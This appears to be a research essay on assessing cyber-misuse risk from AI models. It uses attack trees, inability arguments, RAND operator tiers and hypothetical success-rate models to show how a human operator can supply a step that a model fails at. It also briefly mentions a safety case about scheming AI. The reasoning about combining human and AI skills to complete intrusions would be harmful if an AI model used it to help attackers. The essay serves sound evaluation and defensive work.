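# Human operators and missing AI skills in attack trees: assessing uplift from human-AI teams

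## Attack trees, inability arguments and uplift

Developers of AI models test, usually before release, whether a model could help someone break into computer systems. An intrusion takes several steps, and a model that is good at one can be poor at another. A developer may therefore find that a model completes three of the four steps a certain intrusion needs but fails the fourth every time. The developer then has to judge whether the model is safe with respect to that intrusion.

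If an attack needs four steps and a model can do only three, the model cannot carry out the attack alone. But some users can do the fourth step themselves. Whether the missing skill prevents the attack then depends on who the user is, what they could already do without the model, and how well their work fits with the model's. Computer security researchers draw the steps as an attack tree. AI safety researchers use the term "inability argument" for a developer's claim that a model cannot cause the harm because it lacks a necessary skill, and "uplift" for the difference the model makes to what the user can do.

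### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways to attack something. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of a physical safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is the root at the top of the tree. Below it are four ways to do so: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Some of these split further. For example, the attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner. A step that the analyst does not split further is a leaf.

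The root is an OR node because any one of the four ways into the safe is enough. An AND node requires everything below it. To eavesdrop on the combination, for instance, the attacker has to listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

The analyst then marks each leaf as possible or impossible and works upward. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. With Schneier's illustrative labels, two attacks on the safe are possible, cutting it open and bribing the owner. Other values, such as costs, combine by different rules. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person more raises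 the price of the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to threats.

Each label applies to a particular attacker. Schneier points out that attackers differ in skill, access, money and appetite for risk, and that someone worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a book chapter on the method, similarly notes that its cost estimates assume an attacker who hires other people for the various tasks, and that they could be very different for a skilled intruder. So "impossible" on a leaf means "impossible for this attacker", and the labels for an AI model working alone are one set among many.

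### A tree with four leaves

The intrusion in the opening question fits into a small tree. The root is the theft of data from an organisation, and it is an AND node with four leaves:

- gain entry to the network
- raise access rights above those of an ordinary user
- get past a step that depends on local knowledge or contact with people
- take the data

The third leaf covers various obstacles, such as not knowing which system holds the relevant records or how staff handle unusual requests. If the model can do everything except this, the third leaf is an AI-weak leaf, one that the model under assessment cannot do or rarely does. The four leaves are then labelled possible, possible, impossible and possible, and because an AND node joins them, the root is labelled "impossible".

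This is a crude picture of an intrusion, but some working risk models have nearly the same form. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They decided against full attack trees because a full tree describes one specific network, data at that level is sparse, and experts would have had to estimate too many values. Instead, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. For each kind of attack they kept, broadly, the tactics whose failure would make the whole attempt fail, and they assumed that the attacker must succeed at every one. This is equivalent to a single AND node with at most 14 leaves (a few of which split into specific techniques).

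Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models treat a tactic as either working or failing, and give it a single value even if an attacker uses it several times in one attack. The four-leaf tree has the same faults.

The four-leaf tree also has only one route to the root, which is probably its least realistic feature. Minimal attack sets are a standard tool in attack tree research for trees with several routes. An attack is a set of leaves, and *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) defines it as minimal if it reaches the root and no smaller set inside it does. The four-leaf tree has one minimal attack set, containing all four leaves.

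Now replace the third leaf with an OR node. Below it are the original step (call it "local") and a purely technical detour that gets the attacker to the same place. The tree has five leaves and two minimal attack sets:

- {entry, rights, local, data}
- {entry, rights, detour, data}

All five leaves together would also reach the root, but that set is not minimal because the attacker can drop either "local" or "detour". *ATM* (2023) gives a similarly structured example, in which two minimal attacks on the ground-station database of a small satellite share two steps and differ in one.

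In the variant, a model that fails the local step still has a complete route through the detour. To show that a model cannot carry out an attack alone, a developer needs at least one AI-weak leaf in *every* minimal attack set. The local step is enough in the original tree, but in the variant the model must also fail at the detour or at a leaf that both sets share. Real systems can have many routes. *How hard can it be?* (2024) lists three minimal attacks for the entry stage of a single campaign in MITRE's catalogue, two of them only one step long.

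Adding a leaf to a successful attack in these trees never undoes the success, so the minimal attack sets describe a tree completely. This is true of the diagram by construction, but on a real network an unnecessary step might well set off an alarm. The basic kind of tree, with only AND and OR nodes, also doesn't represent the order of the steps, what one step passes on to the next, or who does each step.

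### Safety cases and inability arguments

A developer who relies on the failed third leaf is making an inability argument. The term comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the practice of writing safety cases from older safety-critical industries. The paper defines a safety case as a structured rationale for believing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if the developer deploys it in a specific setting. "Unlikely" means that the probability over the deployment period is below an agreed threshold, such as 0.1%, and a catastrophe is something like billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. One stolen database would rarely qualify, but the same reasoning applies to smaller harms.

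"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four groups and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond could be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches that it is safe (deference). An inability argument does not rely on refusals or monitoring, so it has to hold with every restriction removed, even if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download.

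Testing directly for the harm would be dangerous, so developers use proxy tasks: test tasks whose results stand in for a capability that they cannot test directly. If the worry is that AI systems will break into a laboratory's servers, a proxy task might be to spot authentication weaknesses, given a list of relevant information. The argument then needs quite a lot to be true. A red team (testers who play the attacker) has to list the strategies that could lead to the harm, about as well as real attackers would. It has to design proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not execute those strategies. The system has to fail them even after extra training on human demonstrations, that training has to be a reliable way of bringing out hidden ability, and the system must not acquire the ability later, while in use. (Goemans and colleagues have since written a template of this kind for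 cyber risks.)

Clymer and colleagues consider inability arguments practical and potentially strong, but they expect them to stop working as models become more capable. They also want a margin of safety, which developers could measure by testing component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous task. By that standard, a model that already completes three of the four leaves in an attack tree has rather little margin, regardless of what a human might add.

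The red team's list covers strategies for "users and/or AI systems", and Clymer and colleagues count harm from human misuse, from autonomous AI and from a mixture of the two. Their framework therefore covers a person who does the local step and leaves the rest to the model. But the proxy task normally tests the model without that person, so if the model fails at the third leaf, this rules out only the strategies in which the model does that step.

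### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the AI than without it. The same attacker's performance without the AI is the baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the person's performance with the AI and H is their performance alone. A value of 1 means the AI makes no difference, and a value of 5 means the person does five times as well with it.

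The ratio depends on what "performance" means, and for cyberattacks it can mean at least four things. The most obvious is success. Murray and colleagues calculate efficacy uplift by dividing the probability that an attack succeeds with AI by the baseline probability. The second is speed, or how soon the attacker finishes. The third is volume, the number of attempted attacks, which Murray and colleagues calculate by multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes. If ten attackers who each try four times a year become fifteen who each try eight times, attempts rise from 40 to 120 and volume uplift is 3, even if no single attack is more likely to succeed. The fourth is the choice of target, where uplift means that an attacker can go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. Murray and colleagues found no simple equation for target uplift, and compared small and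 large targets by the estimated numbers of attackers and successful attacks.

The ratio can also be below 1. In two of the nine risk models, including one of espionage by the most capable states, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of 2025. Those estimates came from language models used in place of human experts, and the reasons they generated were that the tools would cause friction and might mislead their users. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the drop comes from how the language models drew their confidence intervals, so this is weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

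*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word sounds like improvement. It adds that research communities use the term for different questions. Safety researchers use it when asking whether AI creates or amplifies a danger, while researchers who study human performance use it for any measurable gain from access to AI.

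Baselines also cause problems. Murray and colleagues' baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, which they reconstructed mostly from data two or three years old. When the baseline is zero attacks, the relative change is undefined, so the analyst has to estimate the absolute number of attacks with AI, which is harder. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, which they assume does not happen today. The four-leaf tree has the same problem, because a person who can do only the local step never reaches the root alone.

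### Operator tiers

Since the baseline depends on the attacker, an assessment needs some way of sorting attackers by skill and resources. A common choice is the scale of operational capacity that Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, drew up for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on protecting AI models from theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions and use the same five levels. Each level describes an operation roughly comparable to the following:

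| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateur | one person with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | none |
| OC2, opportunistic professional | one broadly capable person | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to the organisation |
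| OC4, leading institution, standard operation | 100 people from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top institution, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | state-level infrastructure and access, built over decades |

The scale classifies operations rather than attackers, so a capable criminal group on a low-priority job counts as OC2. Murray and colleagues apply it to attackers by the highest level their operations reach. For example, an OC3 actor is one whose operations reach OC3 at most.

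RAND combines funding, expertise, staff and access into one dimension, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. It fits worst at OC3, where insiders share a level with criminal syndicates. Insiders have far less money and expertise, but they have access and usually local knowledge. A disgruntled employee with modest technical skills may find the third leaf of the four-leaf tree the easiest.

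### Alone and together

Discussions of AI and cyber risk tend to conflate what the AI does alone, what the person does alone, and what they do as a team. That employee and the model from the opening question make these easier to distinguish. The local step blocks the root when the tree is labelled for the model, and the other three leaves block it when the tree is labelled for an employee who can do only the local step. Between them, though, the model and the employee can do every leaf.

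The team will not necessarily succeed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in experiments a naive combination of people and AI often does worse than the stronger of the two alone. Separate scores for the people and the AI are therefore not enough to predict how the team will perform.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also defines a second ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which divides the team's performance by that of its better member, and counts values above 1 as synergy. One ratio can be above 1 while the other is below it. If a person scores 10 on a test, the AI 60 and the team 40, U is 4, a large uplift for the person, but S is about 0.67, because the AI would have done better alone. An assessor measuring what access to the model adds to this person's abilities needs U. In the four-leaf tree, the employee and the model each score zero alone, so neither ratio is defined, and the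 assessor has to measure how often they reach the root together.

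## Why a missing AI skill does not rule out an AI-assisted attack

A developer who argues from the failed third leaf usually wants to show that the model will not help attackers much. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Every route to the harm needs step L.
2. The AI cannot do L.
3. So the AI cannot cause the harm.
4. So the AI gives attackers no unacceptable uplift.

In the four-leaf tree, L is the local step, and lines 1 to 3 are true of the model by itself. But an employee who can do only the local step goes from no chance of stealing the data to some chance if the employee and the model can work together at all. If there are enough such employees, line 4 is false.

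The argument looks valid only if "cause" changes its meaning halfway through. If "cannot cause" means "cannot carry out alone", line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, but line 4 does not follow from line 3. Clymer and colleagues use a wider meaning, in which an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe happens and would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. In that sense the model does cause the employee's theft, and line 3 no longer follows from lines 1 and 2.

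An intruder who can already do all four steps is also a counterexample, because using the model for three of them may let the intruder work faster or attack more organisations.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) already noted, in one sentence of *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, that users can sometimes supply a capability the model lacks, or outsource it to other people or other AI systems. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. The rule doesn't cover a model that falls one skill short. Some inability claims are broad enough to cover the employee's use of the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". That includes use by someone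 with the missing skill, so a developer who makes this claim needs evidence about people as well as the model.

Premise 1 can also fail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a similar argument about a different danger, misaligned AI. The argument is that a misaligned AI needs two abilities to do severe harm, and that the model does not have both. The reviewers replied that severe harm does not always require stealth, one of the two abilities, and cited the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024.

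### The template by Goemans and colleagues

The step from 3 to 4 can go unnoticed even in a careful argument. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote an inability argument for a hypothetical AI system to show how a developer could argue from test results that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They call it a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could be false in practice.

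They divide cyberattacks into novel ones, which the developer would monitor for after release, and conventional ones, which the developer can list in advance. Each entry on the list is a risk model consisting of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In their example, a "technical non-expert" attacks critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply, by discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities (weaknesses in a system).

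A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst or an engineer, knows little or nothing about cybersecurity and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. A cybersecurity apprentice, one tier higher, has one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as raising an attacker to the equivalent of a higher tier. The developer therefore has to show that the system cannot make a technical non-expert as effective as an apprentice.

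The proxy tasks come in two suites, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Both consist of capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Each suite has score thresholds matching the tiers of attacker. Ideally, the evaluators set the thresholds by watching people from each tier attempt the tasks.

Goemans and colleagues consider the tasks adequate only if failure to score above the threshold in "either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern. This treats discovery and exploitation as two leaves under an AND node, so the attack needs both. If a model scored far above the apprentice threshold at discovery but failed at exploitation, this condition would let the developer set the risk model aside. But that would be right only if nobody using the model could exploit a weakness it had found.

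Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the test measures the AI alone or people using it. Goemans and colleagues list three ways to measure performance: fully automated evaluations, automated evaluations with human oversight, and human uplift experiments, in which people attempt the tasks with the AI's help. If technical non-experts using the AI fail the exploitation suite, the team has failed a necessary step, so the condition is reasonable for that kind of attacker. But if the model fails the same suite in an automated evaluation, a person might still be able to do the step. The template allows both kinds of test under the same condition.

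Goemans and colleagues leave it to the developer to justify, with experiments or expert opinion, that the tasks meet the condition, and do not assert that any real tasks do. Their template also has a separate claim for each suite, and a developer who shows that the model fails both suites has a stronger case than the condition requires.

They come close to the problem when they warn that, because of interaction effects, combined scores within or between the suites may not represent the full breadth of real-world capability. They call such a doubt a defeater, and suggest having outsiders validate the choice of tasks and thresholds. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied a method for assessing confidence to the same template. They distinguish defeaters that contradict a claim or question the quality of the evidence from "undercutting"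 defeaters, which challenge the inference from the evidence to the claim. The possibility that a person can do the missing step is an undercutting defeater. Testing the model alone more carefully would not help, because the developer may already have measured its failure perfectly.

The definition of uplift also has a gap. An expert who uses the AI to attack five times as many targets is still an expert, so by this definition gets no uplift. Goemans and colleagues recognise this limitation and call for a framework that also counts larger and more frequent attacks.

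### Testing the easiest scenarios first

No developer can test every combination of attacker, attack and target. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system cannot enable these, they consider another area of high concern unlikely. The UK's AI Security Institute restates this rule in terms of the system's own actions in its summary of the joint work, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. It says that a system incapable of the easiest risky actions is very likely incapable of harder ones.

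If an AI acting alone fails beginners' exercises, it is sensible to assume that it will probably fail advanced ones. This assumption doesn't carry over to a person working with an AI, because a more skilled person can do more of the work. The attacker in the harder scenario may be able to do the step that the model cannot.

Take the model that is good at discovery and fails at exploitation, and give it to three operators:

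| Operator | Steps the operator can do | Attack without the AI | Attack with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical non-expert | neither | fails | fails, because nobody can do the exploitation |
| Exploitation specialist | exploitation | fails | can succeed |
| All-round expert | both | can succeed | can succeed, perhaps sooner or more often |

A developer who tests only technical non-experts finds no uplift and misses the specialist, who would certainly fail without the AI but could succeed with it.

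It is also unclear which attacker is the "easiest" case. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers mainly by technical skill and resources, and their example of the lowest tier is a disgruntled worker with no technical background. But this worker may well be able to do the local step, which most outside experts cannot. The developer therefore can't tell from a ranking by technical skill who could supply the skill the AI lacks.

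There is little direct evidence on how uplift varies with skill. Among the nine risk models of Murray and colleagues, the largest estimated increase in risk from 2025 AI was for phishing by OC1 amateurs, which easiest-first testing might well catch. Otherwise, they found no clear correlation between the attacker's level and the increase. If they are right, a low result for attackers at the lowest level is weak evidence about those at higher levels. But they call these results illustrative.

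### Three repairs

The easiest fix is to stop at line 3 and claim only that the AI cannot carry out the attack alone. The developer then needs good evidence that the model cannot do L, and a list of attack routes complete enough to show that every route includes L or another step the model cannot do. This claim is worth establishing because an AI that can attack by itself is dangerous even without skilled human help. But it does not rule out misuse by people, so the developer needs a separate argument about that, perhaps one based on safeguards.

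Even the narrower claim can go out of date quickly. TechInformed, covering the International AI Safety Report, reported that AI still could not run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in a controlled environment, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The AI Security Institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability, measured against human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

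A developer who wants to keep line 4 can add the missing premise that no operator in the relevant tier can do L or obtain it. Supporting that premise requires evidence about people. The developer has to test whether members of the tier can do L unaided, and find out whether they could hire someone to do it or buy it as a service, which depends on their budget. The developer also has to check whether the AI can coach a person through L. For instance, a model may fail at L because L involves meeting someone in person, but still give useful advice to a person who can do so.

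These are claims about what a whole class of people cannot do, and the doubts about them add up. Barrett and colleagues worked through a small fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming the components are independent and all necessary. By the same arithmetic, if a developer is 95% sure of each of four claims (that the operators cannot do L, hire someone to do it, buy it or learn it from the AI), the developer can be only about 81% sure that all four are true. The premise is probably easiest to defend when the operators are amateurs and the skill is rare. It is much harder to defend at OC3, where the attackers have money and some are insiders.

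The third repair is to measure the team. The developer recruits people from every relevant tier, including people who can do L, and gives the AI to a randomly chosen half. The developer then compares how often and how quickly the two groups complete the whole attack in a test environment.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* is a trial of this kind, commissioned by the AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges. The trial concerned lower-skilled attackers, so it does not show what a specialist could do with the same AI, and its results apply only to the AI of that time. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) notes that RAND's earlier study found no statistically significant uplift. It concludes that the AI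 of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise.

Team tests can also underestimate uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models did much better than novices with only the internet, but the models alone often did even better. A team may therefore fail because the participants use the AI badly, and real attackers could learn to use it better. Goemans and colleagues add that such experiments are expensive and that participants may lack a real attacker's motivation.

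Automated evaluation with human oversight is a check that takes fewer resources. The evaluator can give the model hints and other help, and Goemans and colleagues suggest varying the amount to find the minimum that the model needs to succeed. The evaluator could do L and leave everything else to the model. If the model then finishes the attack, a person who can do L might well be enough. If it fails, there may be a second AI-weak leaf or a problem at the handover.

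### Where the original argument holds

The original argument works if L is on every route and neither the person nor the AI can do it or obtain it. For example, the records in the four-leaf tree might be on a computer with no network connection, in a guarded building, and the attackers might be amateurs on another continent with $1,000. Every route then requires someone to get to the computer. If the attackers cannot go there or pay someone else to, their chance of stealing the records is zero, however good the model is at the other three steps.

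As with the AI alone, the impossible step can differ between minimal attack sets, as long as each set contains one. But the result applies only to the harm at the root. Attackers who cannot reach the records may still do damage elsewhere in the network, and the developer has to assess that damage with a separate tree.

Line 4 can also be true when some operators can do L. If only the most capable states can do L, and they can already do the other steps as well and as quickly as the model, then the model adds almost nothing for them. Everyone else still can't complete the attack, because neither they nor the model can do L.

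### The objection that people can do any step

This criticism of inability arguments may seem too broad. People can in principle do any step of any attack, so by this reasoning a missing skill would never be evidence that a model is safe, and even a program that only corrects spelling would be dangerous when used by a skilled intruder.

The criticism shows that line 3 alone doesn't establish line 4, but line 4 may still be true. For the spelling program, line 4 is clearly true, because the intruder could already do the whole attack and everyone else still can't. For a more capable model, whether line 4 is true depends on which operators can do L, how many there are, and what they could do before they had the model.

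Murray and colleagues model risk as a combination of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. With invented numbers, suppose that 20 groups can already carry out a certain attack. Each tries once a year and succeeds half the time, which makes ten successful attacks a year. Two AI models can each do every step but one:

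- Model A lacks a step that only those 20 groups can do. If the model doesn't make them faster or more successful, the total stays at ten.
- Model B lacks a step that another 2,000 people can do, none of whom could do the rest. If 5% of them try once a year with the model's help and a fifth of those succeed, they add 20 successful attacks, and the total rises to 30.

A developer who reports only that each model fails at one necessary step would give both the same assessment.

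The increase in risk here comes entirely from the number of new attackers, but in other cases it may come from the success rate or the damage. In Murray and colleagues' estimates, none of the four factors was consistently the main reason for the increase. Attempts per attacker never contributed most, partly because the language models that made the estimates predicted that more attempts would raise the risk of detection.

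The objection does point to a practical problem, which is that a developer can score a model on tasks far more easily than it can count the people who can do L. Without any idea of that number, the developer can infer little about uplift from the model's failure at L. If the skill is rare and hard to buy, though, the failure still rules out most potential attackers, and the developer can reasonably count that in the model's favour.

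## A model in which each step goes to the human or the AI

To work out what a person gains from an AI that fails at one step, an assessor has to put both sets of abilities into the same attack tree. The simplest method, called leaf-wise substitution here, is to assign each leaf to whichever of the two does it better, then work up to the root as usual. The result is a hybrid attack tree, with some leaves assigned to the person and the rest to the AI. Neither name is an established term. The success rates, hours and prices for the operators below are hypothetical.

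### With yes/no labels

Let M be the set of leaves the AI model can do, and H the set the human can do. The team can do every leaf in the union M ∪ H, so it can reach the root if M ∪ H contains all the leaves of at least one minimal attack set.

The AI gives the person a new capability if M ∪ H contains a minimal attack set and H alone does not. If M alone doesn't contain one either, the team can do something that neither member can. This is the case for the AI and the employee in the four-leaf tree:

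- M = {entry, rights, data}
- H = {local}
- M ∪ H = {entry, rights, local, data}

M ∪ H is the tree's only minimal attack set, and neither M nor H contains all of it.

A person might be able to do any of 16 combinations of the four leaves, from none to all. Eight of these include the local step, and a person with any of those eight can reach the root with this AI. In seven of the eight, the person could not have reached it alone. In the eighth, the person is an expert who can do all four leaves and so gains no new capability. These counts don't measure how many people have each combination.

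If the tree has several routes, the team must complete every leaf on at least one of them. Completing half the leaves on each of two routes is not enough.

Yes/no labels ignore how often each step works. Using them for a team also means assuming, by definition, that the AI can never make the person worse off, because M ∪ H always contains H. But in some experiments, real teams did worse than their better member.

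### With success rates

Suppose instead that the AI succeeds at a leaf with probability m, and the person with probability h. Leaf-wise substitution gives the team the larger of the two:

t = max(m, h)

At an AND node, the analyst multiplies the children's probabilities. At an OR node, if the attackers try every child, the probability of success is one minus the probability that every child fails:

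P(OR) = 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)…

The four-leaf tree needs only the AND rule. Operator A is fairly good at the local step and mediocre or poor at the rest:

| Leaf | AI alone | Operator A alone | Operator A with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| entry | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 (AI) |
| rights | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 (AI) |
| local | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 (operator) |
| data | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 (AI) |
| **Whole attack** | **3.2%** | **0.9%** | **38.9%** |

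The team succeeds 43 times as often as operator A alone (U = 43) and 12 times as often as the AI alone (S = 12). The operator improves on the AI only at the local step, raising the success rate from 0.05 to 0.6. At the other three leaves, the AI multiplies the operator's rates by 1.8, 8 and 3, which together give the 43-fold gain.

Operator B is the same as operator A except at the local step, where B's success rate is only 0.05, no better than the AI's. Alone, operator B succeeds 0.075% of the time. With the AI, this rises to 3.2%, again 43 times as high.

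The ratio is the same for both operators because the AI improves the same three leaves by the same amounts. The operator's rate at the local step multiplies the result with and without the AI, so it cancels out of the ratio. The overall success rate still depends on it. In 1,000 attempts, operator A goes from 9 expected successes to 389, while operator B goes from less than one to 32. An assessor who reports only the ratio can't tell these two operators apart, which matters for setting thresholds.

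The ratio can be highest for the least capable operator. If someone with operator B's other skills succeeded at the local step only 1% of the time, the AI would do that step too. The success rate would rise from 0.015% to 3.2%, so U would be 216, but the team would do no better than the AI alone.

### An expert who saves time

Operator C is an expert with success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. This operator is at least as good as the AI at every leaf, so under leaf-wise substitution the attack succeeds 58% of the time with or without the AI. An assessor who looks only at success rates would find no uplift.

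But suppose the four leaves take operator C 10, 40, 5 and 25 hours, or 80 hours in all. The AI can do the first, second and fourth, each with one hour of supervision from the operator. An attempt now takes operator C 1 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 8 hours, so operator C can make ten attempts in the time one used to take. If each attempt has the same 58% chance of success, the expected number of successes per 80 hours rises from about 0.6 to 5.8. Murray and colleagues call this volume uplift.

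The assumption that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one makes little difference here. If operator C gives up at the first failed step, an average attempt takes about 66 hours without the AI and 6 hours with it, so the ratio is still about 11.

The local step takes five of the eight remaining hours. Even if the AI did its three leaves with no supervision, an attempt would still take five hours, and operator C could make at most 16 times as many attempts as before. So the AI-weak leaf limits the uplift to an expert, but the limit is high if a person can do the step quickly.

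Cheaper attempts can also change which targets are worth attacking. Lenin, Willemson and Sari, in *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees*, use a formula for an attacker who is out for profit:

expected outcome = probability of success × profit − expenses

Suppose operator C values an hour of work at $100 and has no other expenses. An attempt without the AI costs $8,000, so it is worthwhile only if the stolen data would bring in more than about $13,700. With the AI, an attempt costs $800, and the threshold falls to about $1,370. Organisations that were too small to be worth attacking become possible targets, although operator C is no better at breaking into them than before.

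### When steps succeed or fail together

Multiplying the success rates is correct only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next. They probably aren't, because an organisation with careful staff and well-maintained systems is likely to be difficult to attack at every step.

In the extreme case, the target organisations rank in the same order from easiest to hardest for every step. A step with a success rate of 0.6 then works at the easiest 60% of organisations and nowhere else. The whole attack works wherever its least reliable step works, so its success rate is the lowest rate among its leaves.

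| Attacker | Steps independent | Steps fully dependent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 3.2% | 5% |
| Operator A alone | 0.9% | 10% |
| Operator A with the AI | 38.9% | 60% |
| Operator B alone | 0.075% | 5% |
| Operator B with the AI | 3.2% | 5% |
| Operator C, with or without the AI | 58.3% | 80% |

Operator A's uplift falls from 43 to 6, and operator B's disappears. The independence assumption therefore accounts for most of the 43 and for the tie between the two operators. Real attacks probably lie between these two cases. Multiplying separate test scores is likely to exaggerate the ratio, because it underestimates how often a weak attacker succeeds by happening on an easy target.

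The comparison of levels is more robust. In both columns, operator A's team succeeds 12 times as often as operator B's. In either case, the AI's failure at the local step is a serious obstacle for operator B but a minor one for operator A.

### Several routes and shared leaves

The OR rule applies when the tree includes a technical detour, because the team then has two ways to get past the third stage. If the AI manages the detour 30% of the time and operator A never does, the team passes that stage with a probability of 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72, and the whole attack succeeds 46.7% of the time instead of 38.9%. The detour helps the AI alone much more, raising its success rate from 3.2% to 21.7%. Operator A's local skill therefore adds less, and S falls from 12 to about 2.

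Applying the OR rule to the two complete routes overstates the attackers' chance of success, because both routes depend on the same entry, rights and data leaves. If the attackers can't get into the network, both routes fail. The local route succeeds 38.9% of the time and the detour route 19.4%, and the OR rule combines these into 50.8% by treating the routes as independent.

A leaf can also appear in several branches of the tree itself. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an office behind a turnstile and a secured door. An intruder can pass the turnstile by distracting the guard ($30) and the door by following an employee in ($80). A forged badge ($100) opens either one. An analyst who works up the tree node by node adds the cheapest options for each obstacle, $30 and $80, and gets $110. But an intruder who can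 use the same badge at both obstacles needs only $100.

The same thing happens with probabilities. If each of the three actions works half the time, the node-by-node calculation gives 0.75 for the turnstile and 0.75 for the door, and so 56% for the office. But the intruder gets in with five of the eight equally likely combinations of success and failure, which is 62.5%. The node-by-node result is too low here because it treats using the badge as two independent actions.

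Lenin and colleagues' method avoids both errors by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of successful leaves that reach the root, so that each leaf counts once. An assessor can apply it to a team by using the team's rates. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added leaf. Lenin and colleagues report that an early exact method could handle at most 20 leaves in a reasonable time, and 20 leaves make about a million combinations. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) proves that even finding the smallest minimal attack in a tree with shared parts is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all large trees of this kind.

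Yes/no labels don't have this problem, because a step that is possible is still possible when counted twice. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* shows more generally that the node-by-node calculation still works with shared leaves if the values are "idempotent", meaning that combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. An assessor with a complicated tree can therefore first use yes/no labels to find out which operators could reach the root at all, and then estimate probabilities only for those.

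### When both try the same leaf

Leaf-wise substitution gives each step to one member of the team. In practice a person might try a step after the AI has failed at it, or the other way round. If their failures are independent, the team's rate at a leaf is

t = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − h)

With this rule, operator A's team succeeds 44.9% of the time instead of 38.9%, and operator B's 7.1% instead of 3.2%. Operator C, who gained nothing from the original rule, improves the most in percentage points, from 58% to 85%. Two capable members who cover for each other's failures are much more reliable than either alone, though operator C would have to use some of the saved hours to redo the AI's work.

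These figures are probably too high. A failed attempt may alert the defenders and end the attack, or the person may not notice that the AI has failed. The obstacle that stopped one member may also stop the other. If the weaker member succeeds only where the stronger one would have, the team's rate is again the larger of m and h. The original rule therefore gives the low estimate, and the rule for independent failures gives a higher one.

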